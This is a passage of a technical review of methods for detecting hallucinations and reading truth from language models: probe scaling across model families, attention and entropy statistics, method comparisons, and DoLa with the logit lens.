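Because the formula multiplies D by √N, probes on small models need many more labels. The last-token probe gets halfway from guessing to its floor with about 1,800 labels on the 0.5B model and about 15 on the 72B model. A researcher who trains a probe on a few hundred statements and finds little in a small model may just have too few labels.

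### How much the family matters

The same size law fits the other four families, with different constants. The last column of this table gives values calculated from each family's fitted curve, to compare the families at one size.

| Family | Models | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Fitted error at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 (0.8B to 9B) | 0.76 | 0.057 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 (about 5B to 31B) | 0.79 | 0.072 |
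| Qwen2.5 | 7 (0.5B to 72B) | 0.86 | 0.094 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 (7B and 32B) | 0.89 | 0.106 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 (3B to 14B) | 0.93 | 0.086 |

An 8B model on the Qwen3.5 curve would have about the same error as the 72B model of Qwen2.5, the preceding generation in the table. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how well probes can read truth from different models, unless the models come from the same family.

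Some of the differences in slope may only reflect which sizes the developers released. OLMo-3 has only two, and a line always fits two points. Wu and Wei tested this effect by refitting the law to runs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes. With two neighbours, a doubling in size multiplied the error by 0.67 to 1.06, depending on the pair. With three, the range was 0.82 to 0.93, which includes Ministral-3's value. Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, however, improve faster than Qwen2.5 does over any comparable range of sizes, so their differences from Qwen2.5 are probably real.

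The effect of size also depends on the dataset. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, trained probes on six models and four public benchmarks, using the output of one attention head per layer and averaging the scores over all layers. These are their AUROCs for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the three benchmarks that supply the statements:

| Benchmark | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueFalse | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
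| HaluEval2 | 0.824 | 0.839 | 0.845 |
| HELM | 0.878 | 0.883 | 0.886 |

Scores on TrueFalse, which consists of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, look flat because they are close to 1. But the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015, so it is multiplied by about 0.79 with each doubling of model size. This is a faster decline than Wu and Wei found for the same family. HELM leaves far more room for improvement, yet its error is multiplied by 0.97 with each doubling. Wrong labels in HELM could explain the slow improvement, since they would limit the scores of large and small models alike.

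On the fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, the AUROC rose from 0.754 at 7B to 0.810 at 32B. This rise is harder to attribute to size because the probe predicts whether the model's own answer will contain an error, so each model's probe is tested on a different set of errors.

Guo and colleagues' results are also consistent with the differences between model generations. On TrueFalse, the error was 0.047 for Llama-2-7B and 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model of nearly the same size.

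*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also reports that more capable models are more likely to have a consistent truth direction, which only some models have. Across the 31 models in *Did You Lie?*, detectors caught prompted lies more reliably in the more capable ones.

### Where in the network truth is most readable

The last-token probe worked best 64% to 80% of the way through all seven Qwen2.5 models, for example at layer 18 of 28 in the 1.5B model and layer 64 of 80 in the 72B model. At the first layer, it did little better than guessing. The last layer was worse than the best one by 0.084 in the 0.5B model but only 0.018 in the 72B model, so always probing the last layer would exaggerate the advantage of large models.

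This range does not always hold for other data. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested the same 1.5B model on a different set of statements and found the peak at layer 16, or 57% of depth. Guo and colleagues found that the best single layer for Qwen2.5-7B was layer 19 on two benchmarks and layer 4 on HELM. The best layer on HELM was different for each of the five training splits, which suggests that many layers were about equally good.

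Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. That would make sense if a model can recall a capital city in its early layers but needs several steps to tell whether an argument holds.

Since the signal is spread over many layers, reading more of them should help. Averaging all layers beat the best single layer by 0.5 to 5 percentage points of AUROC in all 18 combinations of model and statement benchmark that Guo and colleagues tried. Learning a separate weight for each layer made almost no further difference. In Wu and Wei's experiments with a million labels, CC++ beat the last-token probe by 0.08 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models, where one token at one layer holds nearly everything these probes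 can find.

Wu and Wei replaced the linear last-token probe with small neural networks of three widths on 13 base models. The average AUROC fell slightly at every width, by 0.001 to 0.004. At least for statements like these, a linear probe separates the hidden states of true and false statements about as well as a nonlinear one.

### Do larger models have a clearer signal, or just know more?

Larger models have learned more facts, and a probe can't recover a fact from a model's activations if the model never learned it. So the fall in error might have nothing to do with how clearly models represent truth.

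A little arithmetic shows how far this explanation could go. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts in the test. The probe gives high scores to the true statements it knows about, low scores to the false ones, and random scores in between to everything else. A true and a false statement can then only end up in the wrong order if the model knows neither, and even then only half the time. The error is therefore

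E = (1 − k)² / 2

If a model knows 40% of the facts, the error is 0.18, and if it knows two thirds, the error is 0.056. These are the errors of the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, so the entire improvement could come from the largest model knowing 27 percentage points more of the facts, even if the signal for each known fact is equally clear in both.

Nobody measured k in that experiment, but within a single model, whether the model knows the facts clearly makes a big difference to how well a probe works. Vicidomini trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B with two sets of statements. On 45 pairs about common facts that the model reproduces when asked to complete a sentence, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.989. On CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts, the AUROC was 0.854, and the model could produce only 32% of the facts in a sample of 200. The two sets differ in other ways, and 45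 pairs is not many, but the gap is large and can't come from a difference between models.

Mixture-of-experts models help separate the effect of stored knowledge from that of computation per token. Such a model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Wu and Wei tested one from the Qwen3.5 family with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token. Its last-token probe error was 0.044, while the family's curve gives 0.028 for an ordinary model of 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for one of 3 billion. Gemma-4's mixture-of-experts model, with 26 billion parameters and 4 billion active, had an error of 0.071, while its family's curve gives 0.056 and 0.131 for ordinary models of those two sizes. Both errors match ordinary models of roughly 13 to 15 billion parameters. If readability depended only on computation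 per token, they should have matched ordinary models of 3 and 4 billion. A model can store facts in all of its experts, so the results tentatively favour knowledge as the explanation, but they come from only two models.

Other results suggest that larger models have a clearer signal. Wu and Wei built a similar dataset that pairs harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones, such as printing passable twenty-pound notes and printing stage money. Telling these apart takes little factual knowledge, yet the error on Qwen2.5 fell by a factor of 0.75 per doubling in model size, faster than for truth. Error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family. Larger models seem to represent many things more clearly, probably including truth.

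A more direct test would use only facts that even the smallest model gets right. Wu and Wei came close to this with a sycophancy dataset, in which the assistant agrees with a user's claim and the probe must classify the claim as true or false. They kept only facts for which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had answered "yes" to the true statement and "no" to the false one. The larger models' advantage grew on this dataset, with a factor of 0.75 per doubling instead of 0.86, whereas it should have shrunk if it came only from larger models getting more facts right.

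The filter may have let through many lucky guesses. About 72,000 of 576,000 pairs passed, or 12%. A model answering at random, with "yes" 85% of the time, would pass about 13%. The larger models may therefore have learned many of these facts when the smallest one hadn't, and the test doesn't settle the question.

Comparing checkpoints from the same model's pretraining holds size fixed. Wu and Wei's last-token probe had an error of 0.286 on OLMo-3 7B after 10,000 training steps and 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, after 1.4 million steps. The second stage reduced the error to 0.105 in about 3% as many steps. For OLMo-3 32B, the error fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of the first stage and 0.072 in the released base model. The late drops might come from better organised knowledge or from text richer in facts.

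Ravfogel and colleagues tracked both knowledge and readability in checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. To measure readability, they gave the model four CounterFact statements in a row and trained a probe to detect whether the statements before the last one were true or false. In this model, at least, the probe kept improving after memorisation of facts had jumped and then levelled off. However, the final scores were modest, and the probe classified the surrounding text instead of a single statement.

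The evidence suggests that both happen, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes. That would require checking, fact by fact, what each model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probe studies should have done this all along. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has learned nothing about Bissau has no basis for classifying the statement as true or false. A probe trained on the label "false" then learns something about the researchers' labels instead of what the model has learned.

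Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's datasets add a third category, statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary probes have only two categories, and often confidently classify these statements as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate detectors for true, false and neither on 16 models, and concluded that the models carry a distinct signal for "neither". They also found that common probes don't yield a reliable direction that transfers, and in some settings do worse than asking the model directly. These findings are compatible with Wu and Wei's smooth curves, because a probe's average error can fall predictably even if it handles unfamiliar statements badly.

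### Comparing directions without a shared space

Researchers can learn a little about whether models have something in common by refitting probes and comparing how the directions within each model relate to one another. Vicidomini did this with 14 small models from six families. For each pair of true and false statements, Vicidomini subtracted the false statement's hidden state from the true one's, then found the main direction of these differences. A single direction did poorly on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with an AUROC of 0.638 against 0.841 for a full linear probe. This suggests that the truth direction varies with the kind of fact.

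The models' hidden states have different lengths, so their truth directions can't be compared directly. Vicidomini therefore found a separate direction for each category of fact and measured the angles between them, which gives a list of the same length for every model. The lists agreed for all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after a correction for measurement noise. If the truth directions for two categories are close together in one model, they tend to be close together in the others.

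The pattern is absent before the first layer, so the models must compute it. Two models trained from scratch matched the rest more closely than the distilled models did, contrary to Vicidomini's prediction that the pattern came from some models having learned from a common teacher model. The similar angles may have a simpler explanation than a shared way of representing truth, because all 14 models processed the same sentences, and similar categories have similar wording and subject matter.

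## Rerunning entropy and attention measures on new models and datasets

Unlike a probe, an untrained statistic can't be refitted to a new model, so its relationship to falsehood must keep the same sign across models. Its scale must also stay consistent, so that a value that counts as high for one model or subject also counts as high for the next.

A statistic's AUROC can fall when its typical values differ between subjects, even if wrong answers score higher than right ones within each subject. Suppose that a statistic gives right answers 10 and wrong answers 12 in arithmetic, but 20 and 22 in history. Within each subject, the AUROC is 1. If we pool the subjects, the wrong arithmetic answer (12) ranks below the right history answer (20), so only three of the four pairs of right and wrong answers are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. A fixed formula can't learn to subtract the difference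 between subjects, as a probe with thousands of weights could.

### Spread of hidden states across subjects

*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* found this problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study used questions with numerical answers in three subjects: multiplying whole numbers, dating historical events, and counting how often a word appears in a sequence. The model read supplied answers in a fixed sentence template, and the researchers made an answer wrong by adding an offset to the number. These are the AUROCs for the largest errors:

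| Statistic | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Each figure comes from the best of 32 layers, so the statistics look better than they would in use. The best layers were 30 and 31 for multiplication but mostly 14 to 16 for history and counting, so no single layer would match every figure in a table row.

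The pooled figures are close to what we'd expect if the scores for the three subjects didn't overlap. With equal numbers of questions, both items would come from the same subject in a third of the true-false pairs, and the hidden score would order these pairs correctly 71% of the time on average. In the other two thirds, the order would depend only on the subjects and would be right half the time. That gives 0.71/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.57, the same as the study's result.

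The researchers then removed the effect of the subject. For each answer, they made six altered versions by changing the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction, and measured how many standard deviations the original's score lay from the average of the six. All seven texts have the same wording and subject, so those influences cancel out. For the smallest errors, which are the hardest to detect, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score.

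This is a large improvement, but it changes the claim. The original signature was that false text takes up more volume than true text. The new one is that a correct number scores lower than nearby wrong numbers in the same sentence. To use it, someone has to find the part of the answer that might be wrong and list plausible alternatives, which is easy for a date but much harder for an explanation of why a war began.

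The study also altered responses in ways unrelated to the size of the error. Inserting a word like "probably" into a correct multiplication answer raised its hidden score so reliably that the AUROC was 0.99, higher than for the largest errors. Responses that answered a different question from the one in the prompt gave pooled AUROCs of 0.94 for the hidden score and 0.96 for the attention score.

Two other alterations reversed the sign. The researchers made the response incoherent by repeating it several times with a different number each time, and incomplete by cutting it off early.

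| Statistic | Incoherent (repeated) | Incomplete (cut short) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Attention score | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The study concludes that different statistics detect different types of hallucination. A simpler explanation is that the statistics respond to length, since repetition makes a response longer and truncation makes it shorter. Length has a predictable effect on the attention score. If every token spread its attention equally, the second token would give itself a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The average logarithm of these weights falls by about 0.69 each time a long text doubles in length, so short texts would score higher whether or not they were complete. Matrix entropy tends to be higher for longer texts, because more tokens allow the variation to spread over more directions.

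A test's result depends on which kinds of errors its dataset contains. For the same model, the hidden score would seem to replicate well on a dataset full of irrelevant answers but would reverse on one full of repetitive, self-contradictory answers.

A newer measure, *D-Score*, counts the directions in which a text's hidden states vary nearly as much as they do in the main direction. The count stays the same when every hidden state is multiplied by the same number, which removes one source of drift in scale. The study predicts a higher count for unsupported claims because they should add directions that represent conflicting evidence or uncertainty. It acknowledges that a complex true text could also activate many unrelated directions.

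*D-Score* trains no classifier, but it uses validation data to choose the layer, the threshold for "nearly as much" and the count that triggers an alarm. It reports results on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, the same three models that Sriramanan and colleagues used for the original hidden score, so the results can't show whether the predicted sign holds outside the Llama family.

### Sampled answers and supplied answers

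EigenScore could not have succeeded in Aiersilan's comparison, because it samples from the prompt and never uses the supplied answer. Its AUROCs were close to 0.5, while those of refitted probes exceeded 0.9.

One dataset gives "Paris" and "Berlin" as completions of a sentence about the capital of France. If the model's own ten continuations are all "Paris", the score is low, which correctly suggests that the model has learned the answer. But both completions get the same score, so it can't rank one above the other. The expected AUROC is therefore 0.5 however much the model has learned, and the average of Aiersilan's twelve results is 0.500.

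A fair test would let the model answer the question and then grade that answer. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, did this with four models on TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. They used GPT-4 to grade the answers and found AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.84 for EigenScore. Two of the models and one of the datasets are the same as Aiersilan's, which allows a direct comparison on TruthfulQA:

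| Model | EigenScore, supplied answers | EigenScore, the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The figures for the models' own answers are close to the 0.77 to 0.84 that Chen and colleagues reported for older models, which suggests that EigenScore replicates.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also tested models' own answers, comparing 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, but found much weaker results. EigenScore's AUROC on TruthfulQA was only 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at least 0.80 for the same model in the previous study. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 1.0, which produces more varied answers than the 0.5 that Jalilifard and colleagues used. They also graded with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4. Either difference might explain the gap, but neither study tested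 them separately.

In Li and colleagues' results, the dataset mattered more than the model. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. For all five, EigenScore's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.80 on TriviaQA and between 0.51 and 0.61 on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA scores may be lower partly because models repeat the same misconception in every sample, which EigenScore misses. But that would also have lowered the scores in Jalilifard and colleagues' experiment, so it can't be the whole explanation.

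### Does attention spread out or narrow when a model is wrong?

Attention measures have a more basic problem, which is that studies disagree about the sign of the effect. In Aiersilan's experiments, the last token of a wrong answer spread its attention more widely. The effect was strong at the first layer on HaluEval-QA, where attention entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 for Llama, 0.90 for Mistral and 0.87 for Qwen. On the other three datasets, the best of the three layers Aiersilan measured gave AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.77.

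Aiersilan's explanation is that only HaluEval-QA supplies a passage of evidence, and that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the signature is measured at the first layer, where attention depends only on the tokens and their positions, because there is no earlier layer to retrieve facts. The signature replicates across three model families, but it may reflect whether the answer's last word also appears in the passage, or how long the answer is, rather than whether the answer is false.

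Jalilifard and colleagues measured attention across the models' own full responses. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention was again more diffuse in wrong answers. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, entropy hardly differed between right and wrong answers, but tokens in wrong answers attended more to themselves in most heads, especially in the later layers. In Llama and Mistral, tokens in wrong answers attended less to themselves in most heads, although this pattern was less clear.

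van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, reports that wrong answers have attention *further* from uniform, mainly in the most extreme cases. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For every head, van Dijk measured how far the attention of each generated token was from being equal over all T available tokens, and averaged the results over the answer:

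distance from uniform = log T − attention entropy

| Study | Models | Where the study measured attention | Attention in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan | Llama, Mistral, Qwen | Last token of a supplied answer | More diffuse when there is a passage |
| Jalilifard and colleagues | Llama, Mistral | Whole response, written by the model | More diffuse |
| Jalilifard and colleagues | Phi-4, Qwen3 | Whole response, written by the model | About as diffuse, but more on the token itself |
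| van Dijk | Llama, Mistral, Qwen | Each token of the model's own answer | Further from uniform at the extremes |

Attention can become both "more diffuse" and "further from uniform" as a text gets longer, although the two sound like opposites. A head that spreads its attention equally over 4 of 16 tokens has an entropy of 2 bits and a distance from uniform of 4 − 2 = 2 bits. With 8 of 64 tokens, the entropy is 3 bits and the distance is 6 − 3 = 3 bits. If wrong answers are longer than right ones, the difference in length could therefore produce either finding, depending on which quantity the researcher calculates.

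But length probably isn't the main explanation for van Dijk's results. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, answer length and prompt length predicted correctness either no better than chance or only weakly and in the opposite direction.

van Dijk gives a reason to expect either sign. A model that doesn't know the answer may have no particular token to attend to, which would make its attention diffuse. An overconfident model may fix on a misleading token, which would make it concentrated. The results don't clearly favour one account. The difference between right and wrong answers was largest in the extreme tail, which suggests concentrated attention. But when van Dijk replaced each head's average over the answer with its maximum, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.80. van Dijk takes this as evidence of consistent diffusion instead of a few spikes.

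The direction in which attention changes is easy to overlook because van Dijk's detector is a logistic regression on the distances for all heads, and it can give each head a positive or negative weight. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.95 for all twelve combinations of model and dataset, so attention predicts errors in all three families, but it may change in different directions.

Jalilifard and colleagues' results support the same point. Their probe on attention features had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.85 on all four models, even though the underlying patterns differed. Adding each head's average self-attention raised the AUROC by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points for Phi-4 but changed it by no more than 0.3 points for Llama and Mistral. This fits their finding that self-attention is a clearer sign of error in Phi-4.

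#### Tokens and heads

Results also depend on which tokens a study measures. On TriviaQA, van Dijk's probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 using attention during the answer and 0.77 using attention during the prompt, before the model had written anything. Much of the signal therefore reflects the question, perhaps how familiar it is to the model, as with the basketball players in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study.

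van Dijk also concludes that the signal is mostly on factual words, because names made up 73% of the words with the most extreme attention. The evidence for this is thin. The analysis covered 1,445 words, so the most extreme 1% is only about 15 words, of which 11 would be names. But names made up 67% of all the words, so about 10 of the 15 would have been names by chance.

No attention head was selected by van Dijk's probe in all three families. This is weak evidence against replication, because van Dijk matched heads by layer and number. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so heads with the same function could have different numbers in different models. A more informative result is that removing the 50 most heavily weighted heads from the probe for Llama-3.2-3B didn't lower its AUROC on TriviaQA. Many heads must carry overlapping information, so which of them the probe selects may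 be partly accidental.

#### A difference between families, or between tests?

Jalilifard and colleagues' results suggest that the signature depends on the model family. But Phi-4 is about twice the size of their Llama and Mistral models, and Qwen3-32B is about four times the size and was trained to reason step by step before answering. Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the models.

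Model family can't be the only factor, because the sign also differs between studies of a single model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jalilifard and colleagues found less self-attention in wrong answers for most heads. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* reports that the same model's attention score, which rises with self-attention, was higher for wrong answers in all three subjects. The first study used the model's own answers to general questions and examined heads individually, while the second used supplied numerical answers, averaged logarithms over heads and reported the best layer. At least one of these choices must affect the sign.

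Jalilifard and colleagues nonetheless argue that the four models share a deeper signature, "impaired context sharing". Their best evidence comes from treating attention as a network of links between tokens and measuring its Forman-Ricci curvature. This measure from graph theory is low when information has few alternative routes between two tokens. In the last layer, curvature was lower for wrong answers in most attention heads of each model. In the other late layers they examined, this difference was consistent only in Llama and Mistral.

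The broader claim is hard to test because it covers too many patterns, including attention that is too focused on the token itself and attention that is too diffuse. Another of their measures adds up how much attention two tokens give to others. They define a high value as broader sharing of context, but interpret the higher values they find for wrong answers in Llama and Mistral as impaired sharing. If higher and lower values both count as impairment, almost any result from a new model would support the claim.

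### How the methods rank under common settings

Comparing figures from different papers is risky when the questions, graders and samples all differ. Two studies avoid this by running several methods under one set-up. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested its own method and five others on three models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and four datasets. Li and colleagues later included most of the same methods in a much larger comparison. The table gives the range across models of AUROC averaged over all of a study's datasets.

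| Method | Trained? | Zhang and colleagues, 3 models | Li and colleagues, 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check | No | 0.54–0.57 | – |
| EigenScore | No | – | 0.61–0.65 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.60–0.65 | 0.65–0.73 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Yes, on the model's own disagreement | 0.67–0.71 | 0.62–0.78 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | Yes | 0.74–0.78 | 0.73–0.78 |
| ICR Probe | Yes | 0.76–0.82 | 0.59–0.61 |

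LLM-Check, an untrained method from Sriramanan and colleagues, had an AUROC above 0.5 but below 0.6 in all twelve of Zhang and colleagues' tests. The direction of the effect may hold, but the signal is too weak to be of much use. Van Dijk quotes an earlier comparison on Mistral-7B in which LLM-Check's AUROC was 0.48.

EigenScore did better than that, but its average was below perplexity's on all four models. An internal signature should improve on what the model's output already shows, and on average EigenScore did not. Perplexity needs only the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer, while EigenScore needs five more answers and their hidden states.

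Azaria and Mitchell's probe is the most stable method in the table. Its averages are nearly the same in the two studies, although the models and most of the datasets changed. One would expect this of a probe that is retrained each time.

Training doesn't guarantee stability, however. The ICR Probe, which uses a score for how each layer updates the hidden state, was the best method in ten of Zhang and colleagues' twelve tests and one of the worst in Li and colleagues' comparison. Harder datasets don't explain the drop, because it also appears on the three datasets that both studies used. The models here are Llama-3-8B in the first study and Llama-3.1-8B in the second:

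| Dataset | ICR Probe | Azaria and Mitchell's probe |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.77 → 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.77 → 0.92 |
| HaluEval | 0.76 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.86 |

Li and colleagues trained a differently shaped neural network on the ICR scores and stopped after a fixed 15 passes through the data. They acknowledge that their versions of the methods may not match the originals, so the ICR result could reflect a problem with their version rather than with the signature. Even so, ICR's advantage disappeared when another group implemented it, so the method has not yet replicated.

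Li and colleagues' comparison can't show whether a statistic keeps the same sign across models. For each method and dataset, they used the test data to decide whether high or low scores should count as a warning, so none of their AUROCs is below 0.5. A statistic that reversed between two models would therefore appear to work on both.

This adjustment also inflates the AUROCs of weak methods on small test sets. For Llama-3.2-3B, the test set from HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, has only 33 answers, and the reported AUROCs fit a split of 10 and 23 between right and wrong. At that size, a random score would have an average AUROC of about 0.59 after the adjustment. The effect is negligible on TriviaQA, where the test set has 1,964 answers.

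## Retesting disagreement between layers

Chuang and colleagues reported the main gains from *DoLa*, their method of contrasting an earlier layer with the last one, on first-generation LLaMA models.

### DoLa on ten models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using two multiple-choice tasks. On TruthfulQA, they measured MC1, the share of questions for which a model scores the one right answer above all the wrong ones. On FACTOR, they measured how often a model prefers the true continuation of a news passage to several false ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent, without and with DoLa.

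| Model | TruthfulQA (MC1) | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

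Llama 1 is the only model with a clear gain on both tasks. Pythia gained on TruthfulQA but lost on FACTOR. These figures overstate DoLa's benefit, because Da Silva and colleagues tried different layer ranges and different settings of the filter that excludes improbable words, then reported the best result for each model. Llama 1's gain in MC1 appears only with the filter off. At the filter setting Chuang and colleagues used, its MC1 accuracy was 25.5%, about the same as without DoLa.

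An appendix gives Qwen 2 7B a lower starting accuracy, 35.5%, which would turn its loss into a small gain. The appendix's three starting scores for this model are probably a copying error, because they match the scores of a DoLa run to four decimal places.

Part of DoLa's original gain came from a scoring mistake. Chuang and colleagues added up DoLa's raw scores for the tokens in each answer without first converting them to probabilities. Da Silva and colleagues found that the raw scores were all positive, so every extra token raised an answer's total. For example, ten tokens scoring 0.6 each would beat five tokens scoring 1 each. This favored the right answers in TruthfulQA, which are often the longest.

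The mistake mattered most for MC2, the total share of probability that a model gives to the true answers. Chuang and colleagues reported that MC2 rose from 0.41 to 0.64 on Llama 1 7B, but with correct scoring it rose only to 0.52. Da Silva and colleagues also raised the ordinary model's MC2 to 0.62, nearly the reported figure, by adding a constant to its raw scores without comparing any layers.

Later studies found similarly mixed results. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on three Llama 3 models and Mistral-7B. MC1 changed by between −2.8 and +2.2 percentage points, and MC2 fell on all four models. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote its own answers, DoLa reduced the share that were truthful from 89% to 79% but raised the share that were informative from 42% to 66%. This is probably because the model replied "I have no comment" less often, an answer that counts as truthful but uninformative.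 The product of the two shares rose, so the result would look like a success if only the product were reported.

### Why the contrast disappears

To find out why DoLa failed, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers. Both stayed low for most of the network, then started to rise at the same layer. If M is the earlier layer and N the last one, DoLa's preference for the right answer over a wrong one is

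score(right) − score(wrong) = log [q_N(right) / q_N(wrong)] − log [q_M(right) / q_M(wrong)]

The first term is the preference the model already had. If layer M gives both answers the same probability, the second term is zero and DoLa leaves their order unchanged. In the earlier Washington State example, DoLa could correct the answer only because the early layer strongly favoured Seattle.

Yu and colleagues found an extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 1,000 trivia questions, the early-layer predictions had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final predictions. The maximum for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76, so the early predictions were almost uniform. DoLa, which is supposed to pick the most informative layer for each word, nearly always picked the first layer it was allowed to use.

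Da Silva and colleagues suspected that a second stage of pretraining, common in newer models, had pushed the rise into later layers. But in OLMo, the pattern was already there after 100 billion tokens, early in the first stage. They also found no architectural feature that explained which models failed.

### What the logit lens can misread

The logit lens may be part of the problem. It decodes a middle layer as if the remaining layers would add nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT, the lens's top prediction was often the most recent input token.

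They identified two causes. Later layers may add much the same vector to every hidden state, and the lens leaves this out. Models can also represent the same information along different directions at different depths, whereas the lens assumes the directions of the last layer. Their alternative, the tuned lens, fits a correction for each layer:

qⱼ = softmax(φ(Aⱼh⁽ʲ⁾ + bⱼ))

The vector bⱼ approximates what the later layers usually add, and the matrix Aⱼ maps one set of directions to another. Belrose and colleagues trained both to reproduce the model's own final predictions, without using labels of what is true.

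The choice of lens can change the result. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), common words dominated the early layers' top predictions under the tuned lens but were a minority under the logit lens. But in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can explain closed ones, switching to tuned lenses made little difference in a small check with 100 prompts.

The measured disagreement between a middle layer and the last one reflects both real changes in prediction and errors in the lens. These errors vary in size by model, which makes it hard to compare model families. In Gemma 2 9B, the logit lens gave the top token a probability of nearly 1 in early layers, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues saw in Llama. If the early reading is almost uniform across tokens, its divergence from the final prediction is close to the maximum for every answer, and slightly higher when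 the final prediction is more confident. A detector could therefore fail, or reverse its sign, in one family because of the lens.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the lens showed almost no sign of either the factual or the counterfactual answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of their final scores appeared in the last layer. Pythia 6.9B, a model of similar size, didn't show this pattern. The researchers couldn't tell whether the two models work differently or the lens is inaccurate for one of them. Fitting a lens to each model would make the comparison fairer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) did this for an instruction-tuned Gemma because the available lens had been fitted to the base model.

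### Detecting errors instead of correcting them

Layer disagreement could still detect errors even though DoLa failed to improve answers. DoLa needs an early layer that favours the wrong answer, whereas a detector only needs the amount of disagreement to differ between right and wrong answers. For example, if right and wrong candidates always started to rise at the same layer, but that layer came later for questions the model gets wrong, a detector could work even though DoLa would not.

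Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, came close to testing this. They applied the tuned lens to five Llama and Mistral models answering multiple-choice questions, and recorded the layer after which each model's preferred answer stopped changing. On average, right and wrong answers settled at similar layers. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later, and the correlation between being wrong and settling later was positive in 81 of the 85 combinations of model and test. But 58 of the correlations were below 0.3, and the highest was 0.48. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.3 would give an AUROC of about 0.67. The signal is weak, but its sign is more consistent than that of the attention measures.

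In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested DoLa's divergence directly as a detector. They computed the divergence between each layer's prediction and the last layer's, then trained a classifier on these values. They compared this with their own method, which uses the entropy of the logit lens's prediction at three points within each layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the full hidden state.

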